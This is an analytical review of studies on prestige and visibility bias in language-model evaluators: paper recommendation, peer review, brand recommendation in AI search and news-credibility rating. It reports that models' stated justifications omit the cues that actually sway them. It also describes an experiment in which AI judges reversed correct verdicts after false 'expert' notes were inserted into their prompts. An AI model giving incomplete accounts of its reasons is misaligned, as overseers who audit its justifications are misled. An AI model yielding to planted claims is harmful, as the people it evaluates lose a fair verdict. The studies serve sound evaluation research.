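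The direction of the changes is harder to interpret. After inflation, 68.2% of changed picks went to a paper with a higher prestige score, which Jinadu and colleagues call direct evidence of attraction to authority. After the swap, only 40.9% did. This lower share may be a product of the scoring rather than evidence against such an attraction. Suppose a model first picks the paper with 767 citations, which has a prestige score of 0.912. After the swap, it picks the other paper, which now has that record and score. The model has followed the record, but its change counts as a move up only if the new pick is compared with the first paper's new score of 0.157. If it is compared with the first paper's old score, the two are tied.

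About 4% of the changes after the swap were exact ties, which suggests that the researchers used the old score. If so, random changes would tend to count as moves down after the swap and as moves up after inflation, so neither percentage would be good evidence by itself.

How often the models chose the inflated papers is more informative, and inflation had only a small effect on it. They chose one 27.1% of the time, when picking at random would have given 25.6%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them 23.6% of the time, slightly below chance, and Qwen 2.5 chose them 36.5% of the time, well above it. It would be fairer to compare these rates with how often the models picked the same papers before inflation, since mid-ranking papers started below their random share, but the middle group's share rose by only two percentage points.

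The description of this condition is also inconsistent. A chance rate of 25.6% implies that two or three papers in each set of ten had inflated records, but the text describes one. And if mid-ranking papers received only 22.8% of the picks, some of the inflated papers must have come from other groups.

Even a confirmed effect of prestige would not necessarily be visibility bias, because a good venue is some evidence that a paper passed a demanding review. Jinadu and colleagues count any change as bias because the user asked only for the paper that best addresses the question. The records in the experiment were false, but the models had no way to detect this. Nobody independently judged which paper was the best answer, so the test can't show how much weight the records deserved.

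A search-based evaluator might also search for papers and reason at length before choosing. Here the prompt included the papers, so no model searched, and the three frontier models ran without extended reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 did reason before answering, and inflation changed its picks more than any other model's.

### Telling the model to ignore prestige

The 39.2% is an average over three versions of the instructions, two of which told the model to disregard prestige. The neutral version asked for the paper that best addresses the question. The mild version said not to consider author fame, institutional prestige, h-indexes or citation counts. The strong version told the model to ignore "all prestige signals", explicitly including venues, and to judge solely by the abstract.

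| Instruction | Picks changed by the swap | Justifications that mention prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The mild instruction made the three frontier models more sensitive to the swap. The share of changed picks rose from 21.2% to 26.0% for GPT-5.4, from 27.6% to 32.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26.4% to 28.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these increases is statistically significant alone, but the three together are (*p* = 0.02). The mild instruction didn't mention venues, the strongest cue in the pilot, so a model could follow it and still rely more on the venue. This difference in coverage might also explain part of the strong instruction's success, but the two versions differ in emphasis too, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

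Even the strong instruction barely reduced the share of changed picks in the inflated condition, from 21.8% to 21.0%. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that instructions help models resist swapped prestige but not inflated prestige. A simpler explanation is that most of those changes may have been due to chance, in which case no instruction could have prevented them.

Between the neutral and the strong instruction, the models' mentions of prestige fell by 76%, but the picks that changed in response to it fell by only 29%. The researchers call this a "say-do gap" and warn that anyone who audits a model by reading its justifications will underestimate the bias.

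The true gap is probably smaller. Both debiasing prompts told the model to justify its choice by technical merit or research content alone, so they directly suppressed mentions of prestige. The second figure also cannot fall below the rate of changes due to chance. If chance accounts for 21 points, the real influence of the records fell from about 23 points to 10, a drop of more than half but still less than 76%.

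The warning holds even under the neutral instruction, which demands less, because the cues that models mention are a poor guide to the cues that influence them. Venue was the strongest cue in the pilot, yet it accounted for less than 3% of the prestige language detected in the justifications, while citations accounted for 38%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned prestige about twice as often as GPT-5.4 (17.5% against 8.3%), although prestige had a similarly small influence on both. An employer who reads an agent's reasons for rejecting a job applicant should therefore not assume that they are complete.

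### The same manuscript from Harvard and from Bridgewater State

A newly submitted manuscript has no citations and no venue, so a model that reviews it has only the authors' names and affiliations as signs of prestige. Affiliation hardly mattered when the models recommended papers, perhaps because better-known cues were available, but it mattered somewhat more in peer review.

In *Prestige over merit*, first posted in September 2025, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini act as a journal's editor and a specialist reviewer. They attributed ten articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford, Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus, using 40 names that signaled gender and ethnicity. The model judged every combination of article, university and name 50 times on each of five tasks. It also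 judged anonymous versions, for a total of 402,500 responses. The repetition averages out most of the random variation that makes the recommendation test harder to interpret.

The effects were small. A less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The reviewer recommended rejection 7.2% of the time instead of 6.7%, a barely significant difference (*p* = 0.045), and the editor's decisions to reject without review hardly changed. The penalty in the editor's scores is the firmest result. It appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and it remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. A less prestigious university also hurt women more than men. The gap between women's and men's rejection rates was 1.6 percentage points less favorable to women at less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

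The title overstates the result. All ten papers were good enough for a leading journal, so the experiment shows that prestige has some influence when merit is constant, but not whether it outweighs merit. The effect might be larger for weaker papers, where a small difference in score could change the decision.

Showing an author's identity lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points. If the effects of identity and affiliation add up, as they do in the researchers' statistical model, even an author with an unimpressive affiliation, Bridgewater State, was about 1.2 points less likely to be rejected than an anonymous one. That would put people about whom a search finds nothing at a disadvantage, but the evidence is thin. The anonymous versions supplied only 500 responses to each task, so 1.7 points amounts to eight or nine rejections.

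Even when two manuscripts are identical, affiliation might be slight evidence of how carefully a laboratory keeps its records. Howell and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude, from the manuscripts being identical, that affiliation carries no information in their experiment and that any effect of it is bias. Whether a 1% adjustment is too much depends on how often papers that look equally good turn out to be wrong at each kind of university, which the experiment doesn't measure.

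Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) found the same preference in *Justice in Judgment*. They gave nine models 252 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, listing the authors at either a highly ranked university or a lower-ranked one, with eight of each. Both versions of a paper usually got the same rating. Ministral 8B, for example, rated an accepted paper higher with the stronger university in 4.3% of comparisons and with the weaker one in 1.5%.

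The researchers then examined the probability that the model assigned to each possible score. Suppose a model rates a paper 6 with either university, but assigns a 7 a probability of 30% with the stronger university and 28% with the weaker. The ratings tie, but the probability-weighted average score is higher with the stronger university. Ministral's average favored the stronger university in 68.6% of comparisons and the weaker one in 26.6%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret this as a hidden bias that training has masked. They may be right, but these percentages measure only how often each university was favored, and the difference in average score could be a few hundredths of a point.

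The same study also tested the effect of publication record, which is closer to the question of online footprints. The models were told that a paper's author had either 100 publications at top venues or none. Depending on the model, they rated the same paper higher with the long record in roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, and rarely rated it lower. A long publication list is good evidence that someone can do research, but the models had the full paper, so the list should have added less.

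*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) compared named and anonymous versions of 330 economics papers. According to Howell and colleagues, it found higher ratings for elite institutions and for prominent male authors. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also report that AI reviewers favored prestigious institutions over unknown ones.

Howell and colleagues recommend hiding the author's identity instead of instructing the model to ignore it, since a model can't respond to a name it never receives. But when they removed the names while preparing their study, GPT-4o-mini still identified who wrote six of the ten papers, because preprints and press coverage had been in its training data. They had to alter the titles and abstracts before the model could no longer do this. An agent with web access could find the authors by searching for the title.

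### Judges that gather their own evidence

None of these reviewers could check anything for themselves. An agent that can look up the facts might rely less on reputation. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea with AI judges that decide whether another AI agent has completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases or search the web, depending on the task.

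The researchers first had each judge rate every item three times and took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with a note in the prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. When the judge had been right, the note was false. Because the tasks had known answers, the researchers could count how many correct verdicts the judges reversed when given a false note.

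On the web research tasks, which are closest to what a search-based evaluator does, the notes overturned 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's correct verdicts, 27% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, 14% of Qwen3-235B's and 6% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Some of these reversals may be chance. Across all the judges and tasks, the expert's note overturned 31% of correct verdicts on average, while a much weaker note from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned 11%. Chance can't explain most of that difference, though it might explain GPT-OSS-120B's 6%.

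The Claude models had usually found the right evidence and then discounted it. In one case, the judge checked an answer about actors in the *Captain America* films. The answer named a Wikipedia page in a footnote without giving the link. Without the expert's note, the judge decided that the footnote implied the link and passed the answer. With the note, it read the same pages but called the missing link a failure and rejected the answer in all three runs. Brown and colleagues classed 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's as this kind of deference. The two open-weight models more often stopped searching early or invented a reason.

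The Claude models' correct verdicts were somewhat more likely to flip when the models took more steps to investigate, though this may be because hard cases both take longer and leave more room for doubt. Every judge in the main experiment had tools, so the results show that a misleading cue still works on a judge that gathers evidence, but not how much stronger its effect would be on a judge without tools.

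The note also differs from a famous name because it states a verdict on the work itself, whereas a Harvard address only hints at one. In a separate test, Brown and colleagues had Sonnet mark which errors from a list appeared in an agent's work, and added notes claiming that all of them did. Of the errors it had left unmarked, Sonnet then accepted 80% when the note was attributed to a domain expert and 62% when it had no named source. The bare assertion therefore accounted for most of the effect, and the claimed expertise added to it.

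For people with little online presence, the direction of the effect may matter more. On the web research tasks, false notes of failure overturned 53% of correct passes, while false notes of success overturned only 14% of correct failures. If agents treat claims about people the same way, a false accusation would do more harm than false praise would do good, and someone with few other pages about them would have little to counter it. However, a searching agent would normally find such a claim on a web page, not in its instructions. The note had roughly half the effect when the researchers placed it in the middle of the record the judge was reading.

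Some of these notes are true, so ignoring them all would be a mistake. When Sonnet's first verdict was wrong, the expert's note was right, and it led Sonnet to correct the verdict 30% of the time. A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut corrections from 30% to 12%. Whether the warning helps overall depends on how often the notes are true, which a judge can rarely know in advance.

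## Brand recommendation in AI search

The tests on papers and manuscripts isolate the effect of a name, but they don't cover the businesses that AI search engines recommend to shoppers. Brands are the best-measured case for organizations. Researchers can count how often an engine names a brand, look up how many people search for the brand on Google, and put an invented name on its product page. Monaco and colleagues did all three in an audit of live systems and a separate swap test.

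### Popular brands come up more often

The audit used 80 questions that an Italian shopper might ask about insurance, travel, sport, or fashion and beauty, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. None of the questions named a brand. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar answered each question ten times under each of eight conditions, with web search on or off and with either no description of the buyer or one of three, giving 19,200 answers. The audit recorded which of 1,176 brands each answer named, and measured each brand's popularity by how often people in Italy searched for its name on Google.

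A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers out of 100 without web search, and 0.89 more with it. These differences are sizable given that even the most popular fifth of brands appeared in only 1.2% to 5.3% of answers, depending on the engine. With search on, the engines named and cited brands in that fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand in the same sector.

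Some of this difference may come from product range rather than fame. Large brands tend to sell more kinds of product, and the audit's figures don't adjust for this. The 20 sport questions included ones on hiking shoes, running shoes, football boots, padel rackets, treadmills and electric bikes. Adidas is a sensible answer to several of them, while Meindl, which makes hiking boots, is a sensible answer to one. A brand that appears in half the answers to only one question has a rate of 2.5% across the sector, compared with 10% for a brand that does equally well on four.

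The audit includes only brands that at least one engine named five or more times in a sector. So it measures differences among brands that AI search already recommends, and can't show how many brands AI search never mentions.

### What the model remembers and what the search adds

The nearly equal figures of 0.87 and 0.89 suggest that much of popular brands' advantage comes from model memory, and that searching the web doesn't remove it. One likely reason is that the model tends to search for brands already in its memory. GPT writes its first query before it retrieves any web pages, so if the user's question names no brand, a brand name in that query must come from memory. In travel, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT mentioned were in its first query, compared with 7% of the least popular. In insurance, the shares were 8% and 1%.

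This doesn't show that the first search caused the recommendation, since a model that remembers a brand might have named it anyway. A model can also name a brand from memory without any supporting page. Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand the user hadn't, none of the pages it cited mentioned that brand. Monaco and colleagues found the name in at least one source for 95.5% of GPT's mentions, but they used a larger model in a different market, and Chen and Koudas counted only cited pages. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) reports that 43% to 52% of the brands recommended by Anthropic's leading models appeared nowhere in the material they had retrieved, compared with 8% to 29% for OpenAI's models.

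The claim in the paper's abstract that web retrieval "fails to mitigate" the bias is true on average but not in every market. With search on, the advantage of popular insurers on GPT more than doubled, from 0.71 to 1.52 answers per 100, while the advantage of popular sports brands on Perplexity fell from 0.79 to 0.45. Four of the twelve combinations of engine and sector changed significantly, two in each direction. Gemini searched in only 44% of the cases where it could. Its popularity advantage was 0.95 when it searched and 1.34 with search off, but the questions may have differed because Gemini chose when to search.

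The brands in an answer also depended on what the engine searched for. Answers to the same question tended to name similar brands when they came from similar queries, even when the researchers compared the queries with brand names removed. Monaco and colleagues had predicted that this wouldn't happen if the brands came mostly from memory. Between 34% and 39% of the brands that GPT mentioned had first appeared in its later searches, which it could base on what it had already found.

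Search matters most for firms that the model barely knows. Chen and Koudas compared large American internet providers with small vendors of business software. ChatGPT added a brand name to 28% of its queries about internet service but to only 3% of those about the software. It seems to have learned the software vendors' names from a first round of results. The odds that an answer named a software vendor were about 40 times higher if it cited a third-party page that named the vendor. For internet providers, the odds were only four times higher.

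### The same page under an invented name

In the swap test, Monaco and colleagues gave a model a shopping question and five product pages to rank. Web search was off, so the model saw only those pages. The researchers chose a page that the models had ranked near the middle in a pilot run. They changed its brand, product name and web address but kept the description word for word, and they left the other four pages alone. For example, a page about an ASICS running shoe became a page from Nike, Mizuno or Kervino, a brand that doesn't exist. Four models ranked the pages for 24 questions in 38,400 trials, with the order of the pages balanced.

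| Change to the page | Positions gained (out of five) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Real brand and product instead of invented ones | 0.44 | Yes |
| Lesser-known real brand instead of an invented one | 0.19 | Yes |
| Better-known real brand instead of a lesser-known one | 0.05 | No |
| Rewritten text instead of the original | 0.02 | No |

The page ranked 3.21 on average under its own brand and 3.65 under an invented one. This drop of 0.44 positions is larger than the 0.27 positions the page lost when it appeared last instead of first in the prompt.

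Whether the models recognize a brand seems to matter more than how popular it is. A real brand beat an invented one, but a better-known real brand had no clear advantage over a lesser-known one, even though the better-known brand typically had about 240 times as many Google searches. However, the margin of error allows for a popularity effect of up to 0.22 positions, half the size of the main effect. The "lesser-known" brands also included Mizuno, Zurich and Neutrogena, so the test provides little evidence about real firms that a model barely recognizes.

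This is consistent with the audit. Popularity could help a brand get into the answer, because the model recalls it from training or finds pages about it, but matter much less when the model compares pages. The swap test skips the first stage because all five pages are already in the prompt.

*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One product was from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine were from invented brands. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But when an invented brand had a slightly better rating, the models usually recommended it instead. Chu and Hou estimate that an advantage of 0.075 stars was enough for the invented brand to win half the time. Claude Sonnet favored the real brand more strongly, choosing the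 invented brand in only 22% of trials at the smallest rating advantage tested.

Brand recognition therefore matters largely when products are otherwise similar. Chu and Hou report that brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in rankings, while price, ratings and reviews explained 82.4%. The 1.2% understates the importance of brand in close cases, because the experiment included many products that were clearly good or clearly bad. Among products of medium quality, the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 out of ten, compared with 5.6 for the invented brands. An agent that finds almost nothing about two people may also favor the name it knows, because it has little else to compare.

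A familiar name can also hurt a brand. Chen and Koudas gave models short profiles of five competing products, with the brand names either shown or hidden. With names shown, the cable company Spectrum dropped out of ChatGPT's top three in a further 33% of answers, while Google Fiber gained 12 points and Loopio, a small software vendor, gained 16. Many of the questions were about fiber internet, so the model probably ranked Spectrum lower because it is a cable company. A name brings in whatever the model associates with the brand, some of which may be relevant and true.

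Rewriting the page barely helped. Monaco and colleagues tested three kinds of rewrite that kept every fact: clearer headings and lists, smoother prose, and a more authoritative tone. The average gain was 0.02 positions, and the data rule out a gain above 0.05. This result applies only to pages the model is already reading, and it doesn't cover rewrites that add claims, true or false. A rewrite might still help a search engine find the page, since Chen and Koudas found that pages whose titles closely matched users' questions received more citations than other pages on the same website.

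### Small firms that rarely appear

In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) started with a list of brands instead of the models' answers, so they could count the brands that never appeared. They sorted 533 brands into five tiers by prominence and ran 215 commercial questions, such as which payroll software to buy, about 37,000 times on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The first column of figures below covers Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own web search, and the second covers all models and search tools.

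| Tier (example) | Appears in the search for a relevant question | Appears at least once in the audit | Recommended when it appears | Found only by alternative search tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders (Salesforce) | 77% | 100% | 25–41% | 14% |
| Established challengers (Pipedrive) | 60% | 100% | 37–52% | 16% |
| Mid-market brands (Copper) | 23% | 88% | 34–40% | 38% |
| Specialists (Logz.io) | 8% | 52% | 25–36% | 60% |
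| Regional firms (BrightPay) | 3% | 48% | 13–26% | 56% |

Most of the gap arises at the search stage. Once a specialist firm appeared in the search results, the models recommended it about as often as a category leader. Longer conversations didn't help specialist firms. In 750 simulated dialogues, the buyer's follow-up questions were mostly about brands from the first answer and rarely brought in new ones.

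The authors work at Unusual, a company that sells marketing aimed at AI assistants, so they benefit if businesses worry about being invisible. Their choice of brands for each tier also makes the result look more surprising than it is. They drew the leaders from industry rankings such as Gartner's, and AI search engines often read pages based on such rankings. Many of the specialists came from recent classes of the startup program Y Combinator and may have been too new to deserve a recommendation. They counted a question as relevant to a brand if it concerned the brand's sector, even if the brand sells only in another country. A British payroll firm should be missing from most answers to American buyers. Regional firms did appear much more often when the question named their region.

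A possible remedy is to search with several tools, which should find more small firms than relying on one. The last column shows that 60% of the specialist firms that appeared at all did so only when the researchers replaced the model's own search tool with Exa, which searches by meaning, or Brave, a conventional search engine. This doesn't show that Exa and Brave are better at finding such firms, because chance could produce a similar figure. If the three tools get equal numbers of runs and are equally likely to find a small firm, a firm that appears only once in the whole audit has a two-in-three chance of appearing through Exa or Brave. Comparing how often each tool finds such firms per run would test whether the alternatives are better.

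Neither brand audit compares AI search with ordinary search, which might favor famous brands even more. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compares Google's traditional results with its AI products and argues that AI search will benefit niche websites at the expense of popular ones. But its findings are about websites, and an AI search engine can cite an obscure website when it recommends a famous brand.

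### Whether fame tracks quality

An AI that prefers popular brands may be giving good advice. Companies with bad products tend to lose customers, and a well-known insurer has probably paid more claims than an unknown one. Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers. Even the penalty for invented names could be partly sound, because buyers have more reason to believe the promises on a product page when the company has a track record. The penalty was largest in fashion and beauty (0.68 positions), where customers often pay for the name itself, and smallest in sport (0.26).

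There is also evidence that models don't simply favor famous brands, though the result depends partly on how researchers measure fame. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without web search by asking them for cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and cruises. The models never recommended Black+Decker drills or L.L.Bean jackets, and preferred premium brands such as DeWalt and Patagonia. How readily consumers think of a brand had little relation to how prominently the models recommended it. But of five other measures of visibility, Google search interest best predicted a recommendation, which agrees with the Italian audit.

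Monaco and colleagues used search volume and Jack and colleagues used prominence, but neither study measured product quality, so neither can show how much of their advantage popular brands deserved. Two studies of local businesses come closer to showing this.

*Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) found that the restaurants AI models recommended in American cities had three to five times as many reviews as the typical restaurant, but an average rating at most a tenth of a star higher. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026), a study by a company with a commercial interest in the subject, found that four AI assistants never recommended 85.6% of the 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars it counted in two areas of Bali. That share alone proves little, since no assistant can recommend thousands of venues. Venues with more reviews, their own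 website and more mentions elsewhere online were more likely to be recommended, while a higher star rating made no difference to whether a venue appeared. Among recommended venues, those with higher ratings were somewhat more likely to come first.

More reviews do make a rating more reliable, but the benefit fades quickly. Suppose restaurants in a city average 4.2 stars, and a careful evaluator treats that average as if it were worth 20 reviews. A restaurant rated 4.6 in *n* reviews then gets an estimate of

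(4.6*n* + 4.2 × 20) / (*n* + 20)

The estimate is 4.33 with 10 reviews, 4.58 with 400, and 4.60 with 2,000. An evaluator has good reason to prefer a restaurant with 400 reviews to one with 10, but almost no reason to prefer one with 2,000 to one with 400. If most of the restaurants the assistants passed over had hundreds of reviews, the preference for those with several times more looks like visibility bias. However, star ratings are only a rough measure of quality, and the best restaurant for a date may not have the highest average.

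Financial advice gives stronger evidence because official records of misconduct exist. Ibrahim and Zaki found that, without web search, the advisory firms that models recommended were up to 3.6 times as likely as the average registered firm to have disclosed misconduct, even after adjusting for firm size. With search, the recommended firms were less likely than average to have disclosed misconduct. A firm's prominence in training data was therefore a poor sign of honesty, perhaps because misconduct makes the news. Web search can thus improve the quality of recommendations, an effect the Italian audit couldn't detect because it measured only popularity.

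### Describing the buyer

Users can reduce the advantage of popular brands by saying more about what they need. In the Italian audit, a brand with ten times as many Google searches had an advantage of 0.98 answers per 100 when the question didn't describe the buyer. The advantage fell to 0.80 when the question described, for example, a parent new to sport who wanted to spend as little as possible. A second description, which changed only the attitude to price, lowered it to 0.85. A third lowered it to 0.89, but this change was not significant. With most of these descriptions, the engines added price terms to their searches, so they probably found different pages.

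Malthouse and colleagues found that models left out brands they had information about, and that adding a description to the request could bring those brands back. When asked only for a cordless drill, the models never named Craftsman. When the user explained, for instance, that they built things at weekends and weren't a professional contractor, Craftsman appeared in 35% of answers. L.L.Bean rose from zero to only 5% in the same kind of test. When the researchers used language from the brands' own marketing, the rates reached 81% for Craftsman and 89% for L.L.Bean.

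In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) compared the lists that models gave to ten kinds of buyer. The category leaders stayed about 80% the same, while up to 75% of the mid-market brands changed. Much of this was ordinary variation. Across all brands, two batches of answers to the same buyer shared only 42% to 51% of their brands, compared with 22% to 35% for answers to different buyers. The study didn't check whether the new brands suited the buyer, so the different lists weren't necessarily better. Descriptions also don't always work when models recommend people. In the physics audits, requests for early-career physicists returned mostly established ones.

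### From brands to people

The results for brands are only a rough guide to how an agent would judge a person. Models learn about many brands in training but about very few individual accountants or doctors. That training can favor a famous surgeon, but it is no help with most doctors. When Ibrahim and Zaki asked GPT-5.6 Terra for primary care doctors, only 11% of the names it gave without web search matched a clinician in the right city, compared with 64% with search.

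People also share names far more often than brands do. When GPT-5.6 Terra named doctors without search, 46% of those who didn't match anyone in the right city had the name of a real clinician somewhere else. An open-weight model's few matches were no more likely to be primary care doctors than names drawn at random, so they were probably coincidences. The swap test avoids this problem with brands by using invented names that no real brand has, but an invented personal name nearly always belongs to a real person and may also signal gender or ethnicity. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) tested seven models in a randomized experiment and found that they chose physicians mainly on ratings and price, with a small preference for names that suggested a woman or a member of a minority.

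Shoppers can also compare products by price, specifications and thousands of reviews, and in Chu and Hou's experiments such information easily outweighed a familiar name. Nurses and warehouse workers have no star ratings, so there is less evidence to correct a preference for familiar names. But an unknown job applicant usually competes with other unknown applicants rather than with someone famous. In that respect most people resemble the small software vendors, which ChatGPT seldom named from memory and named mainly when someone else's web page mentioned them.

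## Scoring the reliability of news outlets and other sources

News outlets have independent grades of quality, which the brand audits lacked. The company NewsGuard employs journalists to check each news site against nine criteria, such as whether it repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. According to *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, each site gets a score from 0 to 100, and 60 or more counts as reliable. None of the criteria concerns audience size, so the grades don't directly reward fame.

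Well-known outlets still do much better. In the ratings that study used, more than 41% of over 5,000 sites scored below the passing mark of 60, but 99% of a list of mainstream outlets passed. A judge that knows only that NewsGuard has rated a site should therefore put its chance of being reliable at a little under 59%, or at 99% if the judge recognizes the site as mainstream. This gap of about 40 points can be justified because the familiar outlet has a record. The judge penalizes a site for being unknown only when the estimate falls below 59%. That threshold is probably higher for an unknown site that looks like an ordinary local newspaper.

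### Outlets the models decline to rate

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2025) tested whether models could reproduce such grades. They first posted the study in 2023, and their 2024 revision covered eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Each model saw only a site's web address and could not search. It had to rate the site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it did not know the site. They compared the answers for 7,523 sites with a list that combines six sets of human ratings, including NewsGuard's.

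The models agreed more with each other on how to rank the sites (an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 means the same order) than with the human experts (0.59). The published version, which used nine models, found correlations of 0.79 and 0.50, according to *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A developer who treats a unanimous answer from three models as confirmation may be counting the same source three times.

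For 52% of the sites, at least one of the eight models declined to give a rating. Every model refused more often when a site was less popular, and within each company's range, the larger models refused more often. The smaller models were more likely to make something up. Five of the eight models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's, which is aldf.org.

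Refusals therefore mainly affect little-visited sites. Yang and Menczer sorted sites by popularity, not by area served, so it is unknown whether refusals affect local newspapers in particular. They also left the most obscure outlets out of the test. Of the 11,520 sites on the experts' list, they dropped almost 4,000 that were missing from a ranking of the world's 5.5 million most popular websites, though some of these were probably defunct.

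When a model declines to rate an outlet, the effect on the outlet depends on how software handles the refusal. A program that sorts sites by rating without treating −1 as a special case would rank a site the model has never heard of below one it rates 0 and considers a fraud. The documentation for *CRED-1* (2026), a list of sites with known credibility problems, tells developers to treat any site not on the list as "neutral/unknown". Such a rule matters because human ratings also have large gaps. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, Elon Musk's rival to it, and found that two human-made lists of source quality didn't cover most of the citations in either.

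When the models did give a rating, their agreement with the experts had no clear relationship with a site's popularity. This doesn't rule out visibility bias, because a correlation within a group of equally popular sites can't show whether a model underrates the whole group. Suppose the experts rate three obscure sites 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a model rates them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The order is the same, so the correlation is perfect, even though the model rated every site lower than the experts did, by 0.2 on average.

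A better test is whether the model's errors vary with popularity. Yang and Menczer tested for political bias instead, and found that seven of the eight models favored left-leaning American outlets over right-leaning ones, compared with expert ratings. Their public data include each site's popularity, so someone could repeat the calculation for obscure sites. It would have to adjust for politics, because if obscure sites lean right, the models' political bias would look like a bias against obscure sites. Few other datasets include both reliability ratings and popularity figures, which are needed to tell whether a model favors popular sites because they are more reliable or just because they are popular.

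### Reliable or unreliable, with no third answer

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) tested six models on the text of 2,286 news homepages. The models had to label each outlet reliable or unreliable, with no option to decline. They agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rates unreliable. But GPT-4o mini also labeled 32% of NewsGuard's reliable outlets unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick did so for 35%. These figures imply that GPT-4o mini rated at most 43% of all the outlets reliable, while NewsGuard rated 52% reliable.

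Loru and colleagues suggest that a homepage may not show everything NewsGuard checks, such as whether an outlet corrects its mistakes. If that explains the errors, the models treated missing evidence as negative evidence, as PeopleSearchBench does by design. The study has the outside ratings needed to test for visibility bias, but it doesn't report errors by popularity, and all its outlets have a national or international focus. It does report that the models rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than other reliable outlets.

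The models relied surprisingly little on the homepage text. With only the web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.86 when it had the text. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 without the text and 0.79 with it. Most of their accuracy must have come from what they had learned about the outlets in training, or from clues in the address itself, such as the word "gazette".

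Loru and colleagues compared the models' criteria with people's by having 50 volunteers and a set of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents judge Italian outlets following the same steps. Each chose and ranked five of six criteria, read the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups put factual accuracy first. The agents ranked transparency about ownership in their top three, while people often put it last and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

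Among the 27 outlets that both groups judged, the agents rejected 77% of those the volunteers trusted. This disagreement alone doesn't show that the agents judged badly, because the volunteers' verdicts weren't meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. The agents identified every unreliable outlet but did poorly on the reliable ones. Their ranking of criteria is also weak evidence of how they decide, since they chose the criteria before reading anything. When models recommended papers, the reasons they gave didn't reliably reflect the cues that influenced them.

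An evaluator can avoid relying on reputation by reading the articles without the outlet's name. The program in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* does this. Llama 3.3 checks each article against Google results, and the program gives recent articles more weight. If an outlet's newest article is from year *r*, an article from year *y* has a weight of

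1 / (*r* − *y* + 1)

so an article three years older than the newest counts a quarter as much. On 300 outlets, the method matched Media Bias/Fact Check's five grades for factual accuracy 95% of the time. An older method that relied on what models remember about an outlet managed 85%, and most of its errors were among 30 outlets that had appeared only after the models' release. That is good evidence that having no reputation makes an outlet harder to judge. It doesn't establish a penalty, because the paper doesn't report whether those errors were too harsh or too lenient.

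A model can also write a short background check instead of a score. The check can state that the model found little about an outlet, which a number can't convey. But the quality varies. Two expert reviewers for *MEDIAREF* (2026) found Llama 3.3 70B's checks the most informative and easiest to verify, and GPT-5-mini's the worst. One check mentioned a possible right-leaning bias without specifying which views the outlet supported, so a reader had little to verify.

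### When two sources disagree

Schuster and colleagues' experiment with invented sources also shows which kinds of source its 13 models favored. The descriptions in each of the 7,440 conflicting pairs differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and were equally plausible. The researchers recorded the probability a model gave to each version with and without invented sources attached. If a model gives one version 50% without a source, and 70% when that version comes from a civil registry and the other from a social media user, its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without a source removes any preference the model already had for that version.

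The models rated government bodies as most credible, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred government bodies and newspapers to either type of individual. All preferred a claim with a source to one marked "No source available". An academic title made a private individual only slightly more credible to the models.

Trusting a registry over a stranger about a date of birth is easy to defend, because registries keep the records. The models' preference for newspapers with a larger circulation is harder to defend, since circulation measures how many people read a paper and is at best indirect evidence of its accuracy. The experiment can't show how large either preference should be, because the invented papers had no track record and neither claim was true. When the researchers added the answer "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it,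 although the text often gave them little basis for choosing between the claims.

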